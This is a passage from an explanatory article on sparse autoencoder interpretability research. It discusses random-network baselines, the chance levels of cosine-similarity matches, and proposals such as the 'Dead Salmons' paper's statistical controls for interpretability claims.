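Real layers also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random MLPs. The outputs were easier to reconstruct sparsely than random noise, even when the MLP's input was itself random noise. Random layers may therefore add sparse structure as well as preserve the structure already in the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

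This explanation limits what the experiment shows about faithfulness. A random transformer carries information about which token it is reading, so an SAE latent for "trainers" may be perfectly faithful to that model. The result shows that a high explanation score isn't evidence that a model has learned anything. The frozen baselines instead test whether the SAE's latents match what a trained model represents.

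Two earlier results did show a gap between random and trained models. In Bricken and colleagues' work, explanation scores clearly separated random from trained one-layer models. In separate work on board games, SAEs on random models scored far below those on trained ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. For board games, they suggest that useful concepts need not be rare in the input the way words are, so random weights have less to pass on.

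A comment under the forum post *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises Twitter replies from several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks. According to this second-hand account, they accepted the results but thought the explanation pipeline was partly responsible for them. That seems plausible, because the fuzzing test is easy for a latent that fires on one word. With a harder test, abstract latents might count more in trained models' favour.

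### Each measure has its own random level

A similarity of 0.3 may be impressive or worthless, depending on what random directions would give. Korznikov and colleagues use a bound on the chance that a random direction in n dimensions has a cosine of at least t with a fixed one:

P(cosine ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nt² / 2)

Among m random directions, the expected number that reach t is at most m times this. Setting that number to 1 gives a simple estimate of the best match:

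t ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

The estimate is slightly too high because it starts from an upper bound.

| Dimensions | Random directions | Typical size of one cosine | Estimate of best cosine | Typical best cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 2,304 | 73,728 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A best match of 0.3 is therefore below the random level in the small space but more than three times the random level in Gemma's. The chance that any of 73,728 random directions reaches 0.12 in 2,304 dimensions is under 1%. A match of 0.12 would therefore beat chance, but it would be far from showing that the two directions are the same, which is why researchers set thresholds of 0.7 or more.

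These levels assume that random directions are spread evenly, but decoder directions tend to concentrate where activations vary most. If they all lay in just 100 of Gemma's dimensions, the best of 73,728 random matches would be about 0.4. It is therefore fairer to draw the random directions with the same spread as the real ones.

Chance levels differ between measures, even within one study. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) examines latents that disappear when researchers retrain an SAE, and reports three comparisons with chance. Groups of four latents from the retrained SAE could rebuild 12–15% of the lost ones, while random groups rebuilt at most 0.12%. A lost latent and its best match shared 17% of the kinds of token on which either fired, against 0.7% for random pairs. When the study compared whole subspaces, however, a random subspace scored 26–33%, so a score of 15%, which would be strong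 evidence in the first comparison, would be worse than chance in this one.

The random level also depends on which part of the procedure researchers randomise. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests on image models whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to its match in another SAE. Its control keeps both trained SAEs and shuffles only the matches. None of 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, while 54, 230 and 356 of 512 real pairs passed in three settings. Even the lowest rate, 11%, is clearly above chance. A control with random dictionaries would instead have tested whether training the SAEs matters at all.

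A fair comparison also requires equal numbers of SAE latents and random directions. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predicting clinical trial results, compares the two and allows 24 active per token for each. Its classifier kept 107 SAE latents but 408 random directions, so the study also reports results using only the 107 random directions with the largest weights.

### Calls for statistical controls

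*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the whole field needs such controls. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper describes a similar test in which BERT, an older language model, was given random weights and run on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

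Correcting for the number of tests deals with weak correlations like these. It doesn't help when a result is far above chance but no better than a random network would give, as with Heap and colleagues' explanation scores. The paper therefore proposes several controls, each suited to a different question:

- Randomising all weights shows whether a result requires a trained model.
- Randomising one block shows whether it depends on that block.
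- Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe would find a pattern in anything.
- Using partly trained models shows when in training the result appears.
- Rotating the activations at random shows whether it depends on particular axes. (This is useful for claims about neurons, but an SAE trained afresh on rotated activations should do about equally well.)

With B random runs, one can calculate a p-value without assuming any particular distribution:

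p = (1 + number of random runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Twenty baseline runs can give a p-value below 0.05, since the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048. With three runs, the p-value can't fall below 0.25, however large the gap. Many of the proposed controls don't require retraining the language model, but retraining an SAE 20 times takes a lot of computing time. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours to train on a high-end graphics processor.

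Controls can also test the benchmark tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes artificial tasks about features for which the SAEs should have no latent. On these tasks, a good measure shouldn't correlate with how well the SAE recovered its own features. Targeted probe perturbation with 100 latents zeroed failed this check because its correlation with the MCC was 0.75, higher than the 0.46 on tasks about features the SAEs were expected to learn.

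*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, and doesn't claim that controls solve everything. According to the paper, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Comparing against a random baseline can't show which is right, because the red-square latent and a pair of latents for red and square would both beat the baseline. The paper recommends then reporting all the explanations that fit, instead of only the one the method returned.
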